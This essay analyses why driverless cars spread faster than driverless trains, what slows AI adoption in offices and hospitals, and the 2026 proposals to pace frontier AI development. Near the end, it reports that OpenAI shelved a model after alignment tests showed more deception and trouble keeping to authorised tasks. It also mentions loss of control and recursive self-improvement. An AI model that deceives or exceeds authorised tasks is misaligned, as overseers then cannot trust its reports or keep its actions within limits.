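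Waymo gave most of its rides in California even though the state requires permits. Hubbard's September figure works out to about 357,000 rides a week there, roughly 70% of the national total. A company can grow fast under demanding rules if it knows how to satisfy them, and having no rules can slow it down more. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but it moves much more slowly where a city or state has not decided what it allows, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

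New York is the clearest case of a state that requires a driver in the car by law. Waymo got permission in August 2025 to test up to eight cars in New York City, each with a specialist at the wheel. Governor Hochul, who had just vetoed the bill on subway conductors, proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside the city. She withdrew the plan a month later because the legislature did not support it.

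### What the unions asked for

The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, have fought driverless vehicles mostly through legislation. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have limited state control over automated cars. The union persuaded Congress to leave out vehicles over 10,000 pounds, and the bill died in the Senate.

In California the Teamsters backed a bill to require a trained human in every automated truck above that weight. It passed both houses by large majorities in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's regulators already had the powers they needed. The legislature passed a similar bill in 2024, and he vetoed that too.

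Even after the vetoes, California's existing rules barred heavy driverless trucks until the Department of Motor Vehicles wrote new regulations. The department issued its first truck-testing permits, to Aurora and Kodiak, in August 2026. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters had sued days earlier to have the new rules repealed.

Rail unions are in a stronger position than the Teamsters because a contract lets them refuse a change directly, as New York's subway union did. The Teamsters have no contract with Waymo or Aurora, so they have to persuade a legislature and a governor, or a court.

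### What the safety record shows

In the earliest large comparison, Waymo and Swiss Re, which sells insurance to insurers, compared Waymo's liability claims with those against human drivers. The human baseline, adjusted for ZIP code, came from more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles, Insurance Journal reported in 2023. Claims have an advantage over police reports because people file them more consistently, including for many crashes that the police never hear about.

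Over 3.8 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars had no bodily injury claims. At the human rate of 1.11 claims per million miles, they would have had about four. If they were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of seeing no claims would have been about 1.5%. They also had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have had.

A follow-up covered 25.3 million miles.

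| Over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Waymo (2024) also compared its cars with human-driven ones built between 2018 and 2021, which often brake automatically in an emergency. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage did not come only from driving newer cars.

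Waymo helped to write these studies. Both injury claims were still open, and claims can arrive late. Two more claims would have cut the reduction from 92% to 85%. Liability claims depend on blame as well as driving. A robotaxi records every crash from several angles, so Waymo can defeat weak claims that a human driver's insurer might settle. Some of the reduction may therefore come from better evidence.

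The best independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh and colleagues (2026) used the crash reports that a federal order has required since 2021. Operators have to report even scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22% of 736 (Carrier Management, 2026). Only Waymo had published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

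Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. The study left out freeways because Waymo did not use them without a driver at the time, according to Collision Repair Mag.

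Most of the doubt is about judging which crashes count as reportable. The operators write the crash descriptions, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that these often leave out important facts. When Jang had a language model apply a similar test to all operators' reports, it classed 7.5% of crashes with injuries and 17.9% of those with airbag deployments as not reportable because the description never mentioned the injury or the airbag. An error of that size would not change the result, because even if the IIHS researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would have been 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate.

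Waymo's own figures cover much more driving, with 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar streets. The greatest improvement was at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against an expected 169, and about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, against an expected 58.

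The injury figures make Waymo look a little safer than it is, because an empty car has no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger, and that this explained about 42% of the gap in how often crashes injured someone. But airbag deployments, which depend much less on who is in the car, also fell by 82%.

These numbers are large enough to settle the kind of safety question that accident data cannot settle for one-person freight crews. Waymo's cars drive more than 30 million miles every three months in California alone, in cities where crashes are frequent. That is still too little driving to show much about deaths, because at the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only three would be expected over Waymo's whole distance. Driverless trucks have almost no statistical record. A truck fleet that had driven 440,000 miles without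 a crash could still have a true rate of nearly seven crashes per million miles.

Waymo's record also does not apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the paper's benchmark for human drivers, while those of Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, crashed significantly more often. Each company had driven about a million miles or less, so the rates are rough.

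### Who pays after a crash

When a human driver causes a crash, their insurer usually pays. A robotaxi has no driver, so blame moves to the company that owns the car and runs its software. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the driving system as the driver. In California, police could not ticket a driverless car until July 2026, when a new law let them send a notice to the company instead.

This shift could deter a company, because juries may award more against a large business than against an ordinary driver. But fewer crashes offset that. If Waymo has 2 injury claims where human drivers would have 26, its average payment would have to be more than 13 times as large for it to pay more in total. Unlike American passenger railways, robotaxi companies have no federal cap on damages, so they bear more of the cost of bad driving.

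Insurers have to decide how far a good record in one city applies to another, a problem that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) takes up. Credibility weighting is a standard insurance method that blends a company's own record with a general baseline:

expected claims = *Z* × own record + (1 − *Z*) × baseline

*Z* runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the record becomes more informative. In the second Swiss Re study, Waymo had 0.08 injury claims per million miles, against a baseline of 1.03. If an insurer gives Waymo's record a weight of 0.7 in a familiar city, it expects 0.37 claims per million miles. With a weight of 0.3 for a snowy city where Waymo has never driven, it expects 0.75, about twice as many. A new city can therefore cost more to insure even if the cars drive equally well there.

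Deciding who pays for a crash is harder with trucks, because a carrier such as Hirschbach owns the truck, another company built it, and Aurora supplies the driving system. Their contracts have to divide the cost among them.

### What one crash did to Cruise

In August 2023 California let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

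On 24 October the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the department, Cruise had not at first shown officials the video of the car dragging the woman. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and Fortune (2024) blames the company's handling of the accident for the withdrawal. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

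Cruise could probably have survived the crash itself, which a human driver started. But a state that relies on companies to report their own failures cannot easily keep licensing one that it thinks has hidden something. The suspension came quickly and applied only to Cruise, so Waymo, which had its own permits, kept driving in the same city. By contrast, when Washington's metro gave up automatic driving after its 2009 collision, passengers had no other operator to use.

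### Why roads moved faster than rails

A newcomer can put a car on a public road without the consent of any taxi company or railway. The columnist Justin Fox made a version of this argument in Newsday in 2015, after asking Lance Fritz, then the new head of Union Pacific, about driverless freight trains. Fritz said they might make economic sense but were not a priority. Union Pacific owned its network, so it could reduce derailments by investing in longer rails with fewer welds. Google could not rebuild the roads, so it invested in the vehicle and its maps.

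A newcomer would need Union Pacific's permission to run a driverless train on its track and prove Fritz wrong. Rio Tinto avoided this problem by owning everything itself. On the road, a newcomer needs neither ownership nor the owner's permission, but it can still depend on established companies. Within weeks of Aurora's first driverless runs, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put an observer back in the driver's seat, and Aurora agreed. *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) reports that some trucks now run in Texas with no backup driver.

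Freedom to enter is not enough by itself, because truck companies have had the same freedom as robotaxi companies and are years behind. One likely reason is that a loaded truck at 65 mph needs more than 500 feet to stop, so it has to recognise hazards much further away than a taxi on a city street does.

A robotaxi company can start with the people who want to try it, while a metro has to convert a whole line for everyone. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo carried hundreds of thousands of riders before it opened the app to everybody in October 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). But this advantage is smaller than it seems. Pedestrians and other drivers do not choose to share the street with robotaxis, and they are the people most likely to object. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds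 Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Freight customers can also choose between rail and road, and that choice has not led railways to remove their crews.

A much stronger reason is that driverless cars don't need a refit. In October 2026, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new service area in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), while Paris took ten years to convert Line 4. Waymo still needs maps, depots, chargers and staff in each city, and it has spent a great deal on development. The $16 billion it raised in February 2026 would pay for more than 25 conversions like Line 4. But most of the development cost is for software that works in every city, while Paris has to buy platform doors again for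 the next line.

A fourth reason, the saving in labour, may be the most important. If a taxi driver costs $30 an hour and completes two rides in that time, the driver accounts for $15 of each fare. If a metro driver costs $60 an hour and carries 1,000 passengers in that time, the driver adds 6 cents to each fare. The gap is similar in freight, because every truck needs its own driver while a handful of train crews can move hundreds of truckloads. Investors therefore had good reason to fund driverless cars and trucks before driverless trains, even though trains are easier to automate.

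### Early forecasts and the sceptics

Optimists expected driverless cars too soon. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. General Motors planned to mass-produce cars without steering wheels in 2019. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022, and Waymo shelved its truck programme in 2023. These efforts failed mainly because the companies ran out of money or patience before their vehicles drove well enough, not because of regulators.

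Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, explained the delay as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is easy, but that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%, and that driving needs many nines because failures on the road can be so serious. Around 2014, he saw what he considered a perfect Waymo drive, about six years before the public could ride without a driver.

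Karpathy also argued that self-driving was still far from finished. He suspected that Waymo had few cars because they lost money, and that remote staff were doing some of the drivers' work out of sight. Waymo has roughly doubled its fleet since then, so losses are a weaker reason to expect it to stay small, but the finances still support his suspicion that the cars lose money. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division includes other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger that quarter, up from 41.1% the quarter before.

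His point about remote staff also holds up. They helped Waymo's cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, about once every 200 miles, which was no better than in the previous quarter. The staff advise a car that has stopped and sent a request, rather than driving it, much as a control room supports an unattended metro. At four requests per hundred rides, this takes far less labour than a driver in every car. But if the rate stays flat, the number of remote staff will have to grow with the fleet.

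In 2018, Jesse Dunietz worried that social and economic pressures might keep cars from ever becoming fully autonomous. That worry has not come true in the cities Waymo serves, but it has in New York, at least for now. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. In October it had about 4,000, so it would have to double its fleet in ten weeks to reach the first target.

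## AI models in offices, hospitals and AI companies

A robotaxi company sells a finished trip, so its passengers do not have to change how they travel. A business that buys access to an AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT gets a general tool, and has to decide which tasks to give the model, how to check the results and how to rearrange everyone else's work. Models can already do much more office work than most businesses give them. Institutional friction explains some of that gap, but models still fail at many whole projects, and using them saves less money than you would expect from their test scores.

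### What the models can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do paid work from start to finish, using 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for freelance clients. The projects include 3D product models, architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analyses. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. On average, the professionals spent 28.9 hours on a project and charged $633.

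In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name, released in November 2026, succeeded on 99 of the 240 projects, or 41.3%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

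Some of the rise came from giving agents more time and better tools. The first agents had an hour and little software. The center now gives them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises the work until it is good enough or the money runs out. But Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after agents had more time and better software, so most of the later gain probably came from the models.

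Mazeika and colleagues left a lot of ordinary work out of the index, including projects that required talking to people and work that judges could not easily inspect on a screen, such as back-end programming. Every project they included came with all the information needed to do it, whereas an office worker usually has to find out what the client wants and which of last year's files is the right one.

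By the definition used here, even the projects in the index are not yet technically easy, because a system that fails on almost six in ten of them is not reliable. The failures are also expensive. A client with 100 such projects, at the average price of $633, would spend at most $15,000 to have an agent try them all under the center's spending limit of $150 per project for Fable 5. If 41 attempts succeed, the client saves about $26,000 in professionals' fees, which leaves about $11,000, or $110 per project, to pay someone to find out which 41 are good enough.

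Machines cannot yet take over that checking. The center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human judges on older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model with an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

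Models do better on shorter tasks with clear instructions. OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing that take a professional about seven hours. According to Brand and Burnham, by February 2026 experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's 74% of the time. Brand and Burnham expect models that score well on such tests to change how people do their jobs, with more delegating and checking, rather than replace whole jobs.

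### How far people use them

Estimates of AI use in 2026 vary widely because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| The same, businesses with 250 or more employees | 40.7% |
| Customers of one payments company that paid for an AI product in a month | 55.9% |
| Survey respondents worldwide whose organisation regularly uses AI in some function | Nearly 90% |
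| Survey respondents worldwide who credit AI with any gain in operating profit | 37% |
| US employees who use AI at work every day | 16% |
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% |

The figure of about a quarter of businesses comes from a Census Bureau survey of a representative sample. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that tracks the results, shows a rise from 17.3% in November 2025. Older figures are not comparable, because the bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services". When it widened the question, measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

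The Census survey counts a five-person shop and an airline as one business each, so it understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. The 40.7% figure for large businesses comes from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), which charts the results by business size. Willison also found that since 19 October, following an executive order, the questionnaire has called the technology "Super Intelligence", which may affect the answers.

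Estimates based on payments and on managers' reports are higher. More than half of the businesses that are customers of Ramp, a payment card provider, paid for AI in September. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports this as a share of all businesses, but Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explains that the data cover only Ramp's customers and count a subscription even if nobody uses it. The figure of nearly 90% is from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. More than a third of them work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and an organisation counts as using AI if just one team does.

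Surveys of workers show much lighter use. Gallup found that 16% of American employees use AI at work every day (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Frequent users said they spend less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how they collaborate. A study by Gallup and two other organisations found that 28% use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

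*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports tracker data showing that 45.2% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2% of them. In a 40-hour week, that averages about two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved.

An employer gains little from those 53 minutes unless it cuts staff or finds other work for them. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit. The share who reported job cuts because of AI was about half the share who had predicted such cuts a year earlier.

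Other surveys found similar results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% of businesses in the Census survey of winter 2025–26 said AI had not changed their staff numbers, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

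### Radiology ten years after the forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He expected software to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

American hospitals now want more radiologists. In a 2025 article for the magazine Works in Progress, Deena Mousa reported that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

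Software was available. By mid-2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had listed more than 1,200 devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Most makers got clearance by showing that their product was equivalent to one already on sale. Each clearance covers a narrow use, such as flagging a possible brain haemorrhage so that a radiologist looks at that scan first.

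A company has to prove much more if its software will replace the doctor's reading than if it will assist the doctor, but regulators have sometimes approved such systems. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist reading them. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. American radiology clearances through 2025 were for software that assists a doctor.

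Payment rules, regulation and liability also give hospitals reasons to keep radiologists. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors to interpret scans but pays nothing extra for most AI tools. A hospital therefore buys the software from its own budget and saves money only if its radiologists read more scans. Federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. If the software misses a tumour, the patient can sue the doctor and the hospital.

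When Medicare did pay extra for software, clinics adopted it quickly, before anyone knew whether it worked. In 2001 Medicare began covering programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and by 2008 clinics were using them for about three quarters of screenings. In a 2007 *New England Journal of Medicine* study of 43 facilities, Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that the programs led to about 20% more biopsies without clearly detecting more cancers.

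Newer software works much better. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, a program sorted mammograms by risk, so that most went to one radiologist instead of two. The radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers. European screening programmes usually have two people read each mammogram, so a hospital can remove one reader and still have a doctor look at every image. American clinics usually have only one reader, and removing that person would require changing the law.

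The rules explain only part of the demand for radiologists, because reading scans takes about 36% of their time, according to a study that Mousa cites. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and perform procedures. If software halved the reading time, it would free 18% of a radiologist's day, enough to handle 22% more patients. Growth of 4% a year in demand for scans would absorb that gain in five years.

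Hospitals also have good reason to be careful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a widely used tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

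Health care as a whole is keeping up with other industries in using AI. In autumn 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, and their share had grown faster over the year, according to Kent Applied's page. The Census question covers any business function, so a clinic that uses AI only to write up notes or send bills counts as a user. Those tasks don't need FDA approval, and mistakes in them are easier to correct than a missed tumour.

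### Insurance, licences and union contracts

Offices face fewer rules than hospitals, but insurers can make AI riskier to use by declining to cover it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

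Businesses can still use AI under these exclusions, but they have to pay for any harm themselves. Suppose AI saves a firm $200,000 a year and carries a 1-in-200 chance each year of a $10 million claim. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the firm gains $150,000 a year on average. A large company can accept that risk, but a firm with ten employees might go bankrupt from one claim and could reasonably decide not to use AI. The cap on passenger rail damages has the opposite effect, because it lets the operator pay less than the full cost of the harm it causes.

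Insurance can also speed up adoption. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for poorly performing AI since 2018, and if more insurers learn to price the risk, small firms will be able to insure themselves against a ruinous claim. But insurers need claims records to set a price, as they do when a robotaxi company enters a new city.

Professional licensing mostly restricts who may take responsibility for the work. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers may use generative AI but remain responsible for checking what it produces. A 2025 Illinois law goes further and bans anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Violators face fines of up to $10,000.

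Requiring a licensed person to check the work still allows large savings. If a contract takes a lawyer six hours to draft and two to check, a lawyer who has a model do the drafting can handle four times as many contracts. But the rule prevents a company from selling the model's advice directly to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

A regulator can relax a licensing rule in stages, as Australia's rail regulator did when it approved driverless ore trains. In January 2026 Utah gave the company Doctronic a waiver to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor involved in each decision. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and Utah excluded drugs that people commonly misuse, such as strong painkillers.

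A few union contracts strictly limit AI or automation. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that prevented studios from requiring them to use AI. The contract for dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated equipment until 2030. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news outlet Politico had broken its contract with journalists by introducing AI tools without the required notice and human oversight. New York's subway conductors had also won by enforcing a contract.

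Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and most office work requires no licence. Unions and licensing therefore can't explain why three quarters of businesses report no recent use of AI. For most of them, the more likely reasons are that a model saves each worker less than an hour a week, that someone has to check its work, and that nobody has redesigned the job around it. AT&T also had to redesign work when it automated its telephone exchanges.

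### Inside the AI companies

AI companies face almost none of these obstacles in internal deployment, which means using their own models for their own work. They don't need a regulator's approval, a professional licence or an outside customer's agreement to let a model write software, and few of their engineers have a union contract. Most of the work happens on computers, so a model can read the files and run the programs. If the code is wrong, tests often show it within minutes, and the harm usually stays inside the company.

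At an AI company, the people who would have to redesign the work also understand the technology and can change it. If a tool is inconvenient, the company's engineers can build a new version themselves, while a hospital has to ask its supplier for one.

Models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2025 that Claude was writing about 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. In an Anthropic survey of 132 engineers and researchers that August, respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents.

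It is harder to say how much of the research models do, because research includes choosing what to study and judging the results. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, points to one part that outsiders can measure. Models are getting better at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. Faster kernels let a company do more training with the same chips, so this work directly helps build the next model.

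When AI models write 90% of the code, research gets less than ten times faster because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and models remove nine tenths of that time. The researcher still needs 64% of the original time, so the work goes about 1.6 times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, which is expensive and limited, so more ideas may only mean more experiments waiting to run.

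Public releases face much more friction than internal use. From April 2026, Anthropic gave only tightly limited access to a preview of its Mythos model, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. At launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model of the same class that it had made safe for general use. The company later suspended public access for a time, then restored it. Fable 5.2 still sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models.

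These limits all apply to customers' use of the models. Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to send state officials summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The law requires only a report, so a company can use a new model in its own research months before customers can, without outside approval.

### Will diffusion take decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building a product with it and getting people to use the product, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. They expect progress to be slowest where errors are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

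They think organisations are slow to adopt AI even when safety is not an issue, because much of what a company knows is not written down and its employees need time to change their habits. They point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but people used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that diffusion is slow in dangerous fields but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's effect. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives two counterarguments that people who expect faster change might make. AI might adapt to a job, whereas employers had to rearrange jobs around earlier machines. New companies or lightly regulated countries might also adopt AI first and outcompete everyone else, as Uber did by ignoring taxi laws.

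AI also reaches people faster than earlier technologies because it arrives through phones and software they already have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that a fair comparison should measure how much people use each technology, because a computer was expensive and a chatbot can be free.

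On that measure, the recent data support them. The survey that Nordqvist cites put generative AI use at 4.1% of work hours in November 2024, 5.7% in August 2025 and 6.3% in May 2026. The share rose 1.6 percentage points in the first nine months but only 0.6 in the next nine. At the average pace of those 18 months, AI use would reach a quarter of all work hours in about 13 years, or in about 23 years at the slower pace of the last nine months.

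But hours of use are becoming a poor measure, because an agent that does more of the work can lower the figure. If someone spends ten minutes describing a project and an agent then works on it for a day, the survey counts ten minutes. The surveys also predate the newest models. The latest Census figures stop in early October, a month before Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index.

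There is still little evidence that AI can adapt to a company without people doing that work for it. Agents have become better at using ordinary professional software, so businesses need fewer special tools to use them. But the tests give the agent all the information it needs, while adapting to a real company mostly means learning things nobody wrote down. Most firms in the surveys report no change in output or staff, which suggests that people are mainly using AI to do their existing jobs a little faster.

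New companies have a clearer advantage, as Waymo showed in the taxi business. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger and more productive firms, although that does not show that AI made them productive. Where the law requires a licence or a hospital, a newcomer needs the same permission as everyone else. It may also find insurance harder to get because it has no record and little money. Willison's chart shows lower AI use among the smallest businesses, with 23.3% of those with one to four employees using it, compared with 40.7% of the largest.

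Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI deployment will take decades is best supported in medical diagnosis, where a decade of available software has not reduced the demand for radiologists. The forecast is less secure for general office work, because the models improved faster in 2026 than any survey could record, and it fits AI companies worst. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of progress in AI methods matters little by itself, because most benefits and risks come from deployment. But when an AI company uses a model to help build the next one, it is developing and deploying AI at once, and slow adoption by hospitals and insurers does not hold it back.

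## Proposals to slow AI on purpose, and what friction can do for safety

In 2026, many executives and employees at the leading AI companies asked governments to deliberately add friction to building new models. They call this pacing, which means choosing how fast companies develop or deploy a technology.

### From an open letter to a plan for legislation

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the development of the most capable models. The version Willison saw had 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them (Fortune, 2026). They wanted "the option to buy time"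 (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

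That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

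On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was much weaker than the plan Amodei published six weeks later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation, and the investor Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised most of them:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before they release it.
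2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank examiners do.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.
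5. An agency could hold back any model that passed a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

Amodei earlier considered a cap on the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train a model.

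Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day. They want the companies to adopt shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to raise each limit only after proving their safeguards work. Parekh notes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September.

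These proposals and decisions act at different points.

| Proposal or decision | Acts mainly on | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Development | Governments, through an international effort |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Public deployment | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Deployment | Commerce Department, through a court |
| Amodei's principles, November | Development and deployment | A government agency |
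| Altman and Brockman's limits, November | Development | Nobody named |

The difference matters because a company that withholds a model from release can still use it in its own research. A waiting period temporarily restricts that internal use to slow development.

### What a waiting period would do

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the fourth principle. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the extra time let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

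The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei says models cannot yet build their successors without people, but may be able to soon.

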